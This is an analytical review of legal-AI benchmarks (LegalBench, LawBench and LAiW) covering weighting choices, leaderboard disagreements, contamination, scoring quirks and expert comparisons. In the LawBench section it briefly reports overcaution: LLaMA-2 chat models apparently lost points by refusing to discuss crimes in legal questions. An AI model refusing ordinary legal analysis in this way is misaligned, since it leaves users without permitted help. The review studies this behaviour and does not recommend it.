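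The choice of worked examples also affected scores. For eight yes/no tasks, Guha and colleagues made five prompts that differed only in which four examples they contained, two for each answer. On the task about overruling earlier cases, Incite-Instruct, a small open model, scored over 20 points higher with the best prompt than with the worst. GPT-3.5's results also varied significantly on six of the eight tasks.

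These effects are larger than many of the differences between models. Guha and colleagues call their scores a lower bound, since better prompts might raise them. That is reasonable for a single model, but better prompts might not help every model equally, so they could also change the ranking.

### Two averages, two winners

The main results table in the 2023 paper has no overall score, but its averages by type can be combined into one. There are at least two sensible ways to do this. One is to count every task equally, so that interpretation, with 118 of the 162 tasks, gets 73% of the weight. The other is to count each of the five types equally, so that each gets 20%. Applied to the published averages, the two methods give these results:

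| Model | Every task counts equally | Every type counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9 | 77.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.6 | 64.9 |
| Claude-1 | 67.1 | 66.3 |

GPT-4 scores highest whether the average gives equal weight to each task or to each task type. With the same answers, GPT-3.5 scores 3.5 points higher than Claude-1 when tasks are weighted equally, but 1.4 points lower when task types are.

The reversal comes almost entirely from two task types. GPT-3.5 led by 5.2 points on interpretation, and Claude-1 led by 11.4 on rule-recall. When every task has equal weight, the interpretation lead contributes 3.8 points to the overall score and the rule-recall lead only 0.4. When every type has equal weight, they contribute 1.0 and 2.3. Guha and colleagues found both leads statistically significant, so the reversal is more than noise in two nearly equal scores.

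A third method would count every question equally. LegalBench's tasks range from about 50 questions to 9,310, and average 563. This method would probably give the citizenship task and the forum posts about housing too much weight for any law firm's purposes, because they would together make up about 15% of the score despite being only two of the 162 tasks.

Which of the first two methods is better depends on what the score is for. Counting tasks equally makes some sense for a firm that mostly reviews contracts, because LegalBench has so many contract tasks. Counting types equally is better for someone who wants a balanced view of legal reasoning, but it gives five rule-recall tasks as much weight as 118 interpretation tasks, so a quirk in one small task can change the overall score. Anyone who publishes a single LegalBench score should at least state how it was averaged.

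### The leaderboard in 2026

The most extensive recent table comes from Vals AI, a company that tests language models on professional work. Its *LegalBench* leaderboard (2026), updated on October 13, has 151 scored entries, some of which are the same model with different settings. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was first with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. The tenth entry had 86.97%, so the top ten were within 1.6 points of each other.

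Progress since 2023 is obvious from the scores lower in the ranking. GPT-3.5 scored 64.37%, and GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, scored 80.46%. Progress has been slow among the top models. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, was only 1.5 points behind the leader almost a year later.

Newer models do not always score higher. GPT 5.2 scored 82.76%, almost three points less than GPT 5.1, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored more than three points less than Gemini 3 Flash. Each of these drops is larger than the gap between the first and tenth models. They may reflect real losses of ability, but LegalBench is so sensitive to prompts and answer formats that these could also explain the drops.

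Vals AI breaks the results down by question type only in a graph, and doesn't list the tasks, prompts or weights behind the overall figure. The difference between 88.56% and GPT-4's 2023 averages therefore isn't reliable evidence of progress.

### Several tests with one name

Other organisations run only part of LegalBench. In December 2023, Stanford added it to *HELM Lite*, a shorter edition of its HELM benchmark collection. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) chose 5 of the 162 tasks "for efficiency" and used up to five worked examples per prompt. They don't name the five tasks in their announcement.

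They also mark strictly, so a model can lose credit for a correct answer in the wrong format. This matters when a program has to read the answer, but it would matter little to a lawyer. Guha and colleagues saw an extreme case in 2023, when the small open model Vicuna-7B averaged 3.9 on issue-spotting, where random guessing would score 50. Its replies were often blank or full of random characters.

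Stanford's five-task version of LegalBench and Vals AI's version rank models very differently. In May 2025, Gemini 1.5 Pro led Stanford's leaderboard with 75.7%, ahead of GPT-4o. On Vals AI's leaderboard, Gemini 1.5 Pro has 69.08%, while the two listed versions of GPT-4o have 80.12% and 82.21%. The organisations may have tested different releases of Gemini, but that probably doesn't fully explain why it beats GPT-4o on one leaderboard and trails it by at least 11 points on the other. Stanford's leaderboard is also unlikely to keep up with new models, since Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* entered maintenance mode in June 2026.

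Individual papers use different selections of LegalBench tasks. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) uses five, which cover trademarks, judicial ethics, distinguishing sales from services, the function of passages in court decisions, and privacy policies. None tests issue-spotting. In an early paper, "LegalBench" may also refer to the 2022 prototype by Guha and colleagues, which had only 44 tasks.

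One version of the lobbying task tests a different skill. In the original, a model judges whether a bill may be relevant to a company. hakari-bench's *NanoLaw / NanoLegalBenchCorporateLobbying* leaves out the company. A search system gets a bill's title and must find its summary among 319 documents. BM25, a standard word-matching method, put the right summary in its first 100 results every time. Scores on this version don't measure whether a system can tell which laws affect a business.

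Even two broad comparisons of current models disagree. In the *Thomson* report, Chen and colleagues tested ten large models with identical prompts and comparable settings. Five of these also appear under the same names on Vals AI's leaderboard:

| Model | Vals AI | Thomson report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 86.2 | 83.3 | 2.9 |
| GPT 5.4 | 86.0 | 82.3 | 3.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | 84.1 | 82.9 | 1.2 |
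| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.9 | 81.4 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.6 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

All five models score lower in the Thomson report, and their order changes. GPT 5.4 is two points ahead of GLM 5.2 in one column and slightly behind it in the other. Part of the reason may be that Vals AI ran GPT 5.4 at its "xhigh" setting, which lets it reason for longer. A model's score can differ between testers by more than the gap between first and tenth place.

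### What a close race can show

The close scores at the top of Vals AI's table show that many models now handle short, clear-cut legal questions well, but they are weak evidence that the leading models are equally good at law, or that one is better than another.

The simplest problem is that differences between models' scores can be due to chance. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) compares the spread of the top models' scores with the uncertainty in those scores. On the mathematics test Math-500, the top models score within one point of each other, which is too close to tell them apart. Their scores span 11.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, and that is enough to distinguish them.

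Whether a gap between two LegalBench scores reflects a real difference depends on how many questions the tester used. Suppose two models each get 88% of questions right and make their errors independently. With 2,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1 point, so the 1.6-point gap between first and tenth place could easily be due to chance. With all of LegalBench's roughly 91,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.15 points. The gap between first and tenth would then be real, but the 0.05-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 would still be too small to tell them apart.

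Scores may also be approaching a ceiling below 100%, because some questions have no single defensible answer. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) describes this problem in a different test, where models classify how one court decision treats another. A model that answers "criticized" when the answer key has "disagreed with" is marked wrong, although many lawyers would accept its answer.

Vals AI gives an example of such a question from LegalBench's rule-recall tasks, although LegalBench was supposed to avoid them. The question is where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements, and the expected answer is Rule 4, which covers notifying a defendant of a new lawsuit. One model answered that they are mainly in Rule 5, which covers serving later documents, and also mentioned Rule 4. The marker counted this as incorrect. The question doesn't specify which kind of notice it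 means, so the model arguably lost the point for failing to guess which one the author meant.

Plain mistakes in the answer key have the same effect. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such mistakes in seven other benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models. Stronger models normally match the key more often than weaker ones, so where the pattern is reversed, the key is probably wrong. By the consensus of several strong models, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions were mislabelled.

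Land and Bikel trace many of the errors to mechanical labelling rules and to uncorrected mistakes in older datasets. LegalBench could have both problems, because a script generated its citizenship questions and most of its tasks come from earlier datasets. This doesn't establish how many of the 11 points the top model lost are due to errors in the answer key, but Vals AI has tested enough models to run the same check.

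Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained tiny models directly on the public test questions of nine benchmarks in Stanford's collection. The models, the smallest of which had 23 million parameters, scored over 99% on the LegalBench questions but 0% on a science test left out of their training.

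This experiment shows that cheating on LegalBench is easy, but not that any developer has done it. If the leading models had memorised all the answers, they would presumably score closer to 99% than 88%. But they could still have seen some of the questions, and a small advantage would be enough to change their ranking.

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, give more direct evidence of contamination for the tax dataset behind two LegalBench tasks. They showed models the original wording of a question among several close paraphrases and asked which was the original. A model that had never seen the dataset should do no better than chance, after correcting for its preference for certain positions in the list. They conclude that contamination partly inflates performance on this dataset. They also found that performance was unstable when they changed the numbers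 in the cases and the tax rules.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found a larger effect on law questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points when the questions referred to things indirectly. The paper attributes much of the original score to familiarity with particular phrasings, but indirect questions may also be harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

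Finally, the questions may be too easy to separate good models from very good ones. The wording of some contract clauses makes their type obvious, as when a clause on governing law contains the words "governed by the laws of". *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from court records in several countries, recommends checking how many answers a simple keyword search would find. The same check would be easy to run on LegalBench's clause tasks.

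Results from the *Thomson* report also suggest that LegalBench scores do not reflect differences that matter in practice. Google's Gemma4 31B, a fairly small model, scored 83.1 on LegalBench, more than either GPT 5.4 or Claude Opus 4.8, but came last among the small models on a benchmark of longer legal assignments. The legal-AI company Harvey similarly reports that its own training improved a model's performance on such assignments while the model's LegalBench results stayed strong.

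## LawBench: Chinese law by levels of learning

LegalBench is in English and mostly covers US law, so even a very good score on it is weak evidence that a model could help a Chinese court. Fei and colleagues released LawBench in September 2023, a month after LegalBench, to fill this gap. The comparable collections they knew of covered American, European or South Korean law. They argue that legal systems differ too much for one set of tasks to work for every country. Because Chinese judges must base their decisions on statutes, a model mainly needs to know the codes and apply them.

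LawBench leaves out searching for similar past cases, which Chinese judges do as part of their work, because the documents were too long for most models at the time.

### Three levels and twenty tasks

LawBench divides its 20 tasks into memorising, understanding and applying. Fei and colleagues describe this as a simplification of Bloom's taxonomy and give no reason for dropping its three higher levels. As a result, no task requires a model to weigh two sides' arguments or draft a judgment.

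The memorising level has two tasks. In one, the model must recite an article of a law from its number. Asked for Article 257 of the Criminal Law, it should answer that anyone who uses violence to interfere with another person's freedom to marry faces up to two years in prison, or two to seven years if the victim dies. The other task has multiple-choice questions on basic legal knowledge, such as which country's law decides whether a marriage is valid in a divorce case with a foreign element. Fei and colleagues argue that models need this knowledge even if software can look it up, because no search system reliably finds the right provision, a model needs basic concepts to make sense of the results, and searching takes time.

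The understanding level has ten tasks, in which the model works on a given text. In one example, a father says his son tricked him into signing a contract to sell his flat, and the son says his father signed voluntarily. The model must pick the point in dispute from a list of 16, and the correct answer is whether the contract is valid. In other tasks, it picks out the suspects and stolen goods in a sentence from a judgment, or sorts a client's question by area of law. Some tasks involve very little law, such as correcting typing and grammar mistakes or summarising news reports. The example news report is about a fire at a company in Shanghai.

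The applying level has eight tasks. Four follow the steps of a criminal judge, who finds the relevant article, then the charge, then the prison term. Two of these four cover the prison term, one with the text of the statute and one without. In one case, a local official took about 190,000 yuan of village money for his eyeglass factory and later paid it back, and the court sentenced him to ten months. The other four tasks are finding the article that fits an invented scenario, answering exam questions about a case, adding up the money involved in a crime, and advising a member of the public.

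Fei and colleagues expect a model to need the lower-level skills before it can excel at the higher ones, but they call this an intuition and acknowledge that some tasks involve more than one level.

### Output types and marking

Every task also has a second label, for the form of the answer:

| Output type | What the model returns | Memorising | Understanding | Applying | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
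| Single-label classification | One option from a list | 1 | 2 | 1 | Accuracy |
| Multi-label classification | One or more options | 0 | 3 | 2 | F1 |
| Regression | A number | 0 | 0 | 3 | Log-distance (2 tasks), accuracy (1) |
| Extraction | Words from the text | 0 | 3 | 0 | Variants of F1 |
| Generation | Free text | 1 | 2 | 2 | ROUGE-L (4 tasks), F0.5 (1) |

LawBench scores extraction tasks with variants of F1, which give partial credit when a model copies most of the right words. It scores error correction with F0.5, which weights precision more heavily than recall because Fei and colleagues consider introducing a new error worse than missing an existing one.

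Models often surround an answer with explanation, so for most tasks a program must extract the answer from the reply before scoring it. The extraction rules are much stricter for some tasks than others. For classification, the program checks which of the options appear anywhere in the reply. If it finds more than one on a single-label question, it marks the answer wrong. A model that wrote "A, because B applies only to contracts" would apparently lose the mark.

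The scoring rule for the task of adding up money is much more lenient. Because models tend to show their working, the program collects every number in the reply and gives credit if any of them is right. In one example, a man stole 26 chickens, and the document already gives their total value as 2,094 yuan. A model that copied out every number in the document would get full marks without doing any addition.

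Searching for options can also penalise correct answers. In Chinese, as in English, "insurance fraud" contains the word "fraud". Unless the program guards against this, it would count a correct answer of "insurance fraud" as two charges, one of them wrong, and the model's F1 on that question would fall from 1 to 0.67.

When the program finds no usable answer, it records an abstention. Fei and colleagues report how often this happens for each model and task, except in reading comprehension and generation, where the whole reply counts as the answer. The abstention rate counts both refusals to discuss a crime and answers in the wrong format. Refusals seem to have lowered the scores of Meta's LLaMA-2 models. Given one worked example, the 70-billion-parameter base model averaged 20.80 across LawBench, while the chat version, which had also been trained on human feedback, averaged 12.67.

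### Scoring a prison term

Exact matching would be too harsh for prison terms, because a prediction of 11 months is nearly right if the court imposed 10. Fei and colleagues use a log-distance score instead. They describe it in words, as the logarithm of the difference between the predicted and actual terms, scaled to between 0 and 1. One formula that fits the description, if "difference" means the difference between two logarithms, is:

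score = 1 − |ln(p + 1) − ln(a + 1)| / ln(M + 1)

Here p is the predicted term in months, a is the actual term, and M sets the length of the scale. Suppose that M is 215 months, or almost 18 years, so that the divisor is ln 216, about 5.38. If the court sentenced the official to 10 months and the model predicted 20, the difference between the logarithms is ln 21 − ln 11, or about 0.65. Dividing by 5.38 gives 0.12, so the score is 0.88. Other predictions would score as follows:

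| Court's sentence | Prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 20 months | 0.88 |
| 10 months | 36 months | 0.77 |
| 120 months | 130 months | 0.99 |

A prediction that is ten months too long loses 12 points if the correct sentence is ten months, but only about 1 point if it is ten years. This is sensible, since ten extra months matter more to someone with the shorter sentence.

The description could also mean the logarithm of the gap in months. On a scale of similar length, GPT-4's score of 82.62 would then put its predictions typically within two or three months of the court's sentence, which is hard to believe of a 2023 model. Under the formula above, its predictions were typically off by a factor of about two and a half.

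On either reading, a high score is weaker evidence of ability than it looks. With the formula above, a model that ignored the facts and always answered "12 months" would score 0.97 on the official's case and 0.82 on another of the paper's examples, where the sentence was four months. The published results also show that the scoring is lenient. Baichuan-7B, a small Chinese model, scored 0.03 out of 100 on reciting articles and 1.8 on legal knowledge, but 75.71 on prison terms.

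### The 2023 results

Fei and colleagues tested 51 models: 20 multilingual, 22 aimed at Chinese and 9 built for law. OpenAI's GPT-4 came first, with an average of 52.35 zero-shot and 53.85 with one worked example. These are the zero-shot averages of GPT-4 and five others:

| Model | Memorising | Understanding | Applying | All 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.3 | 54.4 | 54.1 | 52.35 |
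| ChatGPT | 25.9 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 42.15 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat (aimed at Chinese) | 26.3 | 32.7 | 45.1 | 37.00 |
| Fuzi-Mingcha (legal) | 16.5 | 30.1 | 40.9 | 33.05 |
| ChatLaw-13B (legal) | 21.6 | 28.2 | 41.2 | 32.76 |
| Wisdom-Interrogatory (legal) | 29.2 | 25.5 | 39.3 | 31.41 |

The legal models did worse than the best general ones, but legal training could still help. The developers of Wisdom-Interrogatory roughly doubled the average score of its base model, Baichuan-7B, which was only 15.09. Wisdom-Interrogatory also had the highest score of all 51 models on reciting articles, 43.05 against GPT-4's 15.38. Fei and colleagues concluded that developers had started from weak models and would do better to train stronger ones.

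The average score of Fuzi-Mingcha, a legal model, fell by more than four points when the prompt included a worked example, although examples helped GPT-4, ChatGPT and Qwen-7B-Chat. Fei and colleagues suspect that training mostly on legal instructions had made the legal models worse at following other kinds of prompt.

### Do the levels rank difficulty?

GPT-4 averages 35.3 for memorising, 54.4 for understanding and 54.1 for applying. Scores should fall from the first level to the last if applying the law is harder than remembering it. However, these averages don't establish that GPT-4 is better at applying Chinese law than remembering it, because each one mixes metrics that run on different scales.

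GPT-4's memorising average combines an accuracy of 55.2 on the knowledge questions with a ROUGE-L score of 15.4 on reciting articles. Without the recitation task, the average rises to 55.2, the highest of the three levels. The applying average includes the two prison-term tasks, where even poor models scored above 70. Without those two tasks, GPT-4's applying average drops from 54.1 to 44.6. Leaving out these three of the 20 tasks therefore reverses the order.

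The knowledge questions (memorising) and the case-analysis questions (applying) allow a fairer comparison between two levels. Both sets come from JEC-QA, a dataset built from China's national exam for lawyers, and both have four options per question and are scored by accuracy. GPT-4 got 55.2% of the knowledge questions and 48.6% of the case questions right, and ChatGPT got 36.0% and 27.4%.

Newer models also do better on knowledge questions than on case questions. *LegalOne* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on both kinds of JEC-QA question, and all 15 scored higher on knowledge. GPT-5 scored 60.9 on knowledge and 57.8 on cases, and Kimi K2 Thinking, a large Chinese model, scored 69.5 and 61.2.

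When the source and the metric are the same, applying the law seems somewhat harder than remembering it, as Bloom's order would suggest. This doesn't show that one skill depends on the other. Showing that would require checking whether models fail on a case mainly when they don't know the rule that decides it.

### Prison terms with and without the statute

The two prison-term tasks together test whether seeing the law helps a model predict a sentence. Both give the model the facts and the charge, but only one includes the text of the relevant article. Fei and colleagues wanted to imitate a system that looks up the law before answering, and they expected the text to help because it states the range of possible sentences.

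Adding the text of the law to the prompt mostly didn't improve scores. GPT-4 scored 82.62 without the text and 81.91 with it, and ChatGPT fell from 78.75 to 76.84. In the full zero-shot results, only 17 of the 51 models did better with the text. Fei and colleagues conclude that simply adding retrieved law to a prompt may not improve answers, and that getting models to use it well is an open problem.

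The experiment is a weak test of that conclusion, because the statute often gives little guidance on the exact sentence. In one example, a man broke into a fellow villager's home, smashed belongings and later paid compensation. The article allows up to three years in prison or a short period of detention, and the court imposed four months. A model that had guessed 12 months would already be within the range, so the article would give it no reason to change its answer. The court's choice within the range depends on circumstances such as the compensation, which both versions of the prompt include.

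The statute may also have been missing from the longest prompts, because Fei and colleagues put it at the end and cut off the end of any prompt longer than 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). This probably affected a minority of questions, since the case material averaged only about 940 characters.

A better test would use questions that the article's text can settle, such as whether a proposed sentence exceeds the legal maximum. If models failed even when given the article, it would be much clearer that they couldn't use it.

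### Fuzi-Mingcha and the risk of leaked questions

Fuzi-Mingcha had the best average of the nine legal models, but only because it scored 97.59 on reading comprehension, where the model finds the answer to a question in a court document. GPT-4 was next with 56.50. Fei and colleagues suspect that contamination explains Fuzi-Mingcha's score. The model was weak on many other tasks, and got only 7.8% of the four-option knowledge questions right, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

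That is the most natural explanation, though the score alone isn't enough to tell whether the developers had trained on the test questions or on very similar ones from the same public dataset. Either way, removing the reading task lowers Fuzi-Mingcha's average from 33.05 to 29.65 and drops it behind ChatLaw-13B and Wisdom-Interrogatory in the ranking.

LawBench is particularly exposed to this problem because most of its tasks come from public datasets, many of them from Chinese legal-AI competitions, and developers train models on the same datasets. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2024) report in *LawGPT* that they trained a model on 20,000 JEC-QA questions and on a collection of legal consultations that LawBench also uses. The survey *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists LawBench itself among the data sources of a later model, InternLM-Law.

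Training on the same material doesn't guarantee a good score, however. The model that Zhou and colleagues trained scored only 6.2% on LawBench's case-analysis questions, which come from JEC-QA. So contamination is possible even when a score is ordinary, though an unusually high score is still a reason to suspect it.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use LawBench, mostly to test new training methods rather than to rank the leading models. Pang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Legal-R1*, give two scores for each model, one from traditional metrics and one from another language model acting as judge:

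| Model | Traditional metrics | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | 62.40 | 68.77 |
| Legal-R1 | 57.36 | 63.97 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.83 | 62.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.70 | 40.20 |
| LegalOne | 23.25 | 41.02 |

The best of these is ten points above GPT-4's zero-shot average from 2023. But the last two rows show the risk of comparing scores across papers. On traditional metrics, Qwen3-8B scored 12 points lower than Qwen-7B-Chat, a much older model from the same family that averaged 37.00 in 2023. Weaker legal knowledge is an unlikely reason. A different test setup is more plausible, and so is an answer style that suits the metrics badly, since Qwen3-8B scored over 15 points higher with the AI judge. The judge's scores are also questionable, because the judge was DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, the model at the top of the table.

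Charge prediction gives another reason to doubt the metrics. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, trained a version of Qwen3-8B on millions of examples from Chinese court documents. It scored 0.848 on a LawBench task labelled AP, apparently article prediction, where GPT-4 scored 0.525 in 2023. On CP, apparently charge prediction, it scored only 0.666, though this was the highest score among the models they tested. On their own benchmark of real Chinese cases, the same model scored 0.974 on predicting charges, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.975 without the special training. LawBench's cases may be harder, but a gap this large suggests that its answer key or its way of matching charges is lowering the scores.

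General models still beat the legal models of 2023. In *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026), the best older legal model scored about 0.29, while most general Chinese models scored between 0.30 and 0.55. Li and colleagues left older legal models out of their comparison because those models were so far behind.

It no longer holds for every new legal model, and the advice to start from a stronger base model seems to have been good. LegalOne, the 8-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues built on Qwen3, averaged 62.4 on JEC-QA, compared with 44.6 for the ordinary Qwen3-8B, 59.4 for GPT-5 and 65.3 for the far larger Kimi K2 Thinking. But LegalOne and Qwen3-8B are almost level in the LawBench results from Pang and colleagues, so LegalOne's advantage on exam questions may not extend to the rest of LawBench.

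The pessimism about retrieval also looks dated. In Legal-R1, one model selects what law or past cases to look up and searches again if the results aren't enough, then another model writes the answer. With 8 billion parameters, the system scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4-Mini, which had no retrieval. Pang and colleagues also removed training examples that overlapped with the benchmarks, which makes contamination a less likely explanation. Simpler systems with a fixed search step scored about 32 to 33 on the traditional metrics, still well above Qwen3-8B on its own. These scores are averages across LawBench, so they don't show whether today's models would predict a prison term better when given the statute.

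## LAiW: Chinese law by the steps of a judge's syllogism

LawBench takes its levels from education, whereas Dai and colleagues wanted LAiW's to follow a judge's work. They object that computer scientists had defined most existing legal tasks with little regard for legal practice. A court considering a language model needs to know which step of a case the model is likely to get wrong, which a score for finding names in a document doesn't show. They also criticise DISC-Law-Eval, an earlier Chinese benchmark, because it doesn't group its tasks by legal ability and relies on GPT-3.5 to grade longer answers.

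LAiW therefore groups its tasks into levels that follow the steps of the legal syllogism, in which a judge finds the law and the facts and derives a decision from them. Legal and AI experts designed the levels together. Almost all the questions come from existing datasets, many of them from CAIL, a series of Chinese legal-AI competitions, so LAiW addresses the objection mainly by regrouping tasks that computer scientists were already using.

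### Three levels and fourteen tasks

The first level, basic information retrieval, covers finding the premises. The second, legal foundation inference, covers intermediate results and outcomes. The third, complex legal application, is meant to require the whole chain of reasoning. *PLawBench* (2026), a newer benchmark of legal practice, reports that LAiW has 11,605 questions.

| Level | Task | What the model does |
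|---|---|---|
| Basic information retrieval | Article recommendation | Picks one of three articles of the Criminal Law |
| | Element recognition | Picks one of 20 key points, such as unpaid wages, in a labour dispute |
| | Named entity recognition | Copies out the suspect, victim, time, stolen items or their value |
| | Judicial summarisation | Summarises a court document |
| | Case recognition | Says whether a case is criminal or civil |
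| Legal foundation inference | Controversy focus mining | Picks the point in dispute from ten options |
| | Similar case matching | Says which of two cases is more like a third |
| | Charge prediction | Picks one of three charges |
| | Prison term prediction | Picks one of three ranges of sentence |
| | Civil trial prediction | Says whether a claim succeeds fully, partly or not at all |
| | Legal question answering | Answers a multiple-choice question from the national judicial exam |
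| Complex legal application | Judicial reasoning generation | Writes the court's reasoning |
| | Case understanding | Copies the passage of a court document that answers a question |
| | Legal consultation | Advises a member of the public |

Dai and colleagues simplified many of these tasks. For article recommendation, they kept only cases under three articles and summarised all three in the prompt, so a model can find the major premise without knowing the code. For charge prediction, they kept three of the original dataset's 149 charges. Theft and intentional injury are possible answers in both tasks, although article recommendation is supposed to test finding the law and charge prediction is supposed to test reaching a result. GPT-4 scored 99.2 on article recommendation and 100 on charge prediction.

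Case recognition can be even easier. One example begins with a county prosecutor's office accusing a defendant named Zhang of having 128 poplar trees felled without a permit. The mention of a prosecutor is enough to show that the case is criminal.

The complex level includes tasks as different as judicial reasoning generation and legal consultation. For judicial reasoning generation, the model receives a plaintiff's claims and the court's findings of fact in a dispute over a private loan, and writes the part of the judgment that begins "the court holds that". This is the closest LAiW comes to the whole syllogism, though the court has already settled the facts. In one legal consultation, a driver who collided with a tricycle coming out of a petrol station asks who is more to blame.

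Case understanding is much less demanding, although Dai and colleagues call it complex reasoning. The model only has to find the right clause in a document and copy it, without supplying a rule or drawing a legal conclusion.

### From fourteen scores to one

LAiW scores classification by F1, generated text by the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and named entities by accuracy. It averages the tasks within each level and then averages the three levels:

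total = (basic + inference + complex) / 3

GPT-4, for example, scored 37.2 on judicial reasoning, 96.2 on case understanding and 42.7 on consultation, which gives 58.69 for the complex level. It scored 80.92 on the basic level and 69.27 on inference, so its total is:

(80.92 + 69.27 + 58.69) / 3 = 69.63

The complex level has only three tasks, so each makes up a ninth of the total score, twice as much as an inference task. Copying the right clause out of a document, one of the complex tasks, therefore counts as much as predicting the charge and the prison term together.

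The F1 scores can also overstate a model's ability. Each classification question has one right answer, so LAiW has to calculate F1 for each possible answer and average the results. The published figures are consistent with an average that gives common answers more weight, which would let a model score well by always choosing the most common answer.

Dai and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which exposes this. It is 1 when a model's answers match the key perfectly and about 0 when they have no relation to it. On civil trial prediction, the legal model HanFei had an F1 of 66.8 and the highest accuracy of any model tested, 76.8%, but its correlation was only 0.02. A model that gave the most common answer, perhaps "claim granted", almost every time would be expected to score this way. GPT-4's F1 was less than four points higher, but its correlation was 0.27, so its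 answers did depend on the facts to some extent.

In similar case matching, even GPT-4 scored close to chance, choosing the right case 56.9% of the time. ChatGLM, a general Chinese model, got 55.0% with a correlation of exactly zero, apparently by giving the same letter for every question.

### Do legal models lack legal logic?

Dai and colleagues tested 18 models, seven of them trained for law. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had the highest totals. The best legal model, Fuzi-Mingcha, scored 40.6 by the same formula and also trails three general Chinese models. General models also beat the legal models of 2023 on LawBench.

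The main finding is that six of the seven legal models scored higher on complex application than on the basics. The exception, ChatLaw, has no scores in the results table for two of the three complex tasks. The higher scores on complex application are strange if the levels are steps in a judge's reasoning, because a judge who can't find the law or the key facts shouldn't be able to write a sound decision. Dai and colleagues conclude that the legal models are good at generating text but lack legal logic.

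The finding depends heavily on case understanding, the copying task. The last column of this table isn't in the paper. It is a recalculation from the published task scores, with case understanding left out of the complex level:

| Model | Basic | Inference | Complex | Complex without case understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.9 | 69.3 | 58.7 | 39.9 |
| ChatGPT | 76.0 | 58.3 | 58.0 | 41.6 |
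| Fuzi-Mingcha (legal) | 39.7 | 27.5 | 54.7 | 41.8 |
| Lawyer-LLaMA (legal) | 30.8 | 6.4 | 50.5 | 32.9 |
| LexiLaw (legal) | 41.3 | 8.9 | 43.7 | 25.2 |

When case understanding is excluded, LexiLaw's complex score drops to 16 points below its basic score, and Fuzi-Mingcha's complex score is only 2 points above its basic score, down from 15. The other four legal models that fit the pattern still score higher on the complex level than on the basic level, three of them by only two to four points and LaWGPT by about nine.

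Even these smaller gaps are hard to interpret, because ROUGE and F1 are different scales. Under ROUGE, a wrong answer usually gets some credit and a good one scores much less than 100, whereas a wrong label gets no credit under F1. A model can therefore score 33 on writing and 31 on classification without being better at writing.

The middle level seems to support the paper's argument better, but the low scores there mostly reflect a failure to reply in the required form. Lawyer-LLaMA scored only 6.4, far below its complex score even without case understanding. The paper reports that it gave no usable answer 99% of the time on charge prediction and 96% of the time on prison terms. LexiLaw gave no usable answer to 95% of the charge questions, which required a code number from the prompt, such as 69 for theft. These models may also not have known the law.

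The failures of HanFei and ChatLaw on the charge questions are harder to excuse. HanFei gave a usable answer to over 99% of the questions, but only 17% of its answers were right, and its correlation was almost zero. ChatLaw answered 97% of them and had a correlation of 0.01. Neither model could reliably match a description of a theft to the code for theft, even with only three options. The codes may have caused the errors, but even so, a court clerk could not use either model for this task.

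At least seven of the nine general models other than GPT-4 and ChatGPT also scored higher on the complex level than on the basics, so legal training isn't what produces the pattern. The clearest case is the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, a mostly English model with no special legal training. It scored 0.6 on writing a court's reasoning, so it produced almost nothing of use there. Yet its complex score was about twice its basic score of 11.1, because it got 56.1 on case understanding. This doesn't show that LLaMA could handle complex legal work, and the legal models' complex scores should be read with the same caution.

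A fairer test would use the same cases at every level. For each case, a model would name the governing article, pick out the decisive facts and then write the court's reasoning. If its reasoning were just as good when it had chosen the wrong article, that would be evidence that it writes fluently without following legal logic. LAiW takes its tasks from different datasets, so its scores don't allow this comparison.

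### Experts compare the answers

Dai and colleagues also asked three experts to compare six models' answers with reference answers, on 50 judicial reasoning questions and 50 consultations. The experts were graduate students from the research team who specialised in criminal law. They saw the answers in shuffled order, without the models' names, and marked each one as better than the reference or not, so a tie counted as a loss. This table gives the average win rate across the three experts, with each model's automatic score on the same kind of task:

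| Model | Reasoning: wins | Reasoning: ROUGE | Consultation: wins | Consultation: ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 38% | 37.2 | 85% | 42.7 |
| ChatGPT | 35% | 35.6 | 79% | 47.5 |
| Fuzi-Mingcha | 65% | 49.6 | 51% | 34.1 |
| HanFei | 59% | 51.3 | 33% | 27.4 |
| LexiLaw | 31% | 25.9 | 24% | 24.5 |
| Lawyer-LLaMA | 30% | 34.0 | 51% | 31.8 |

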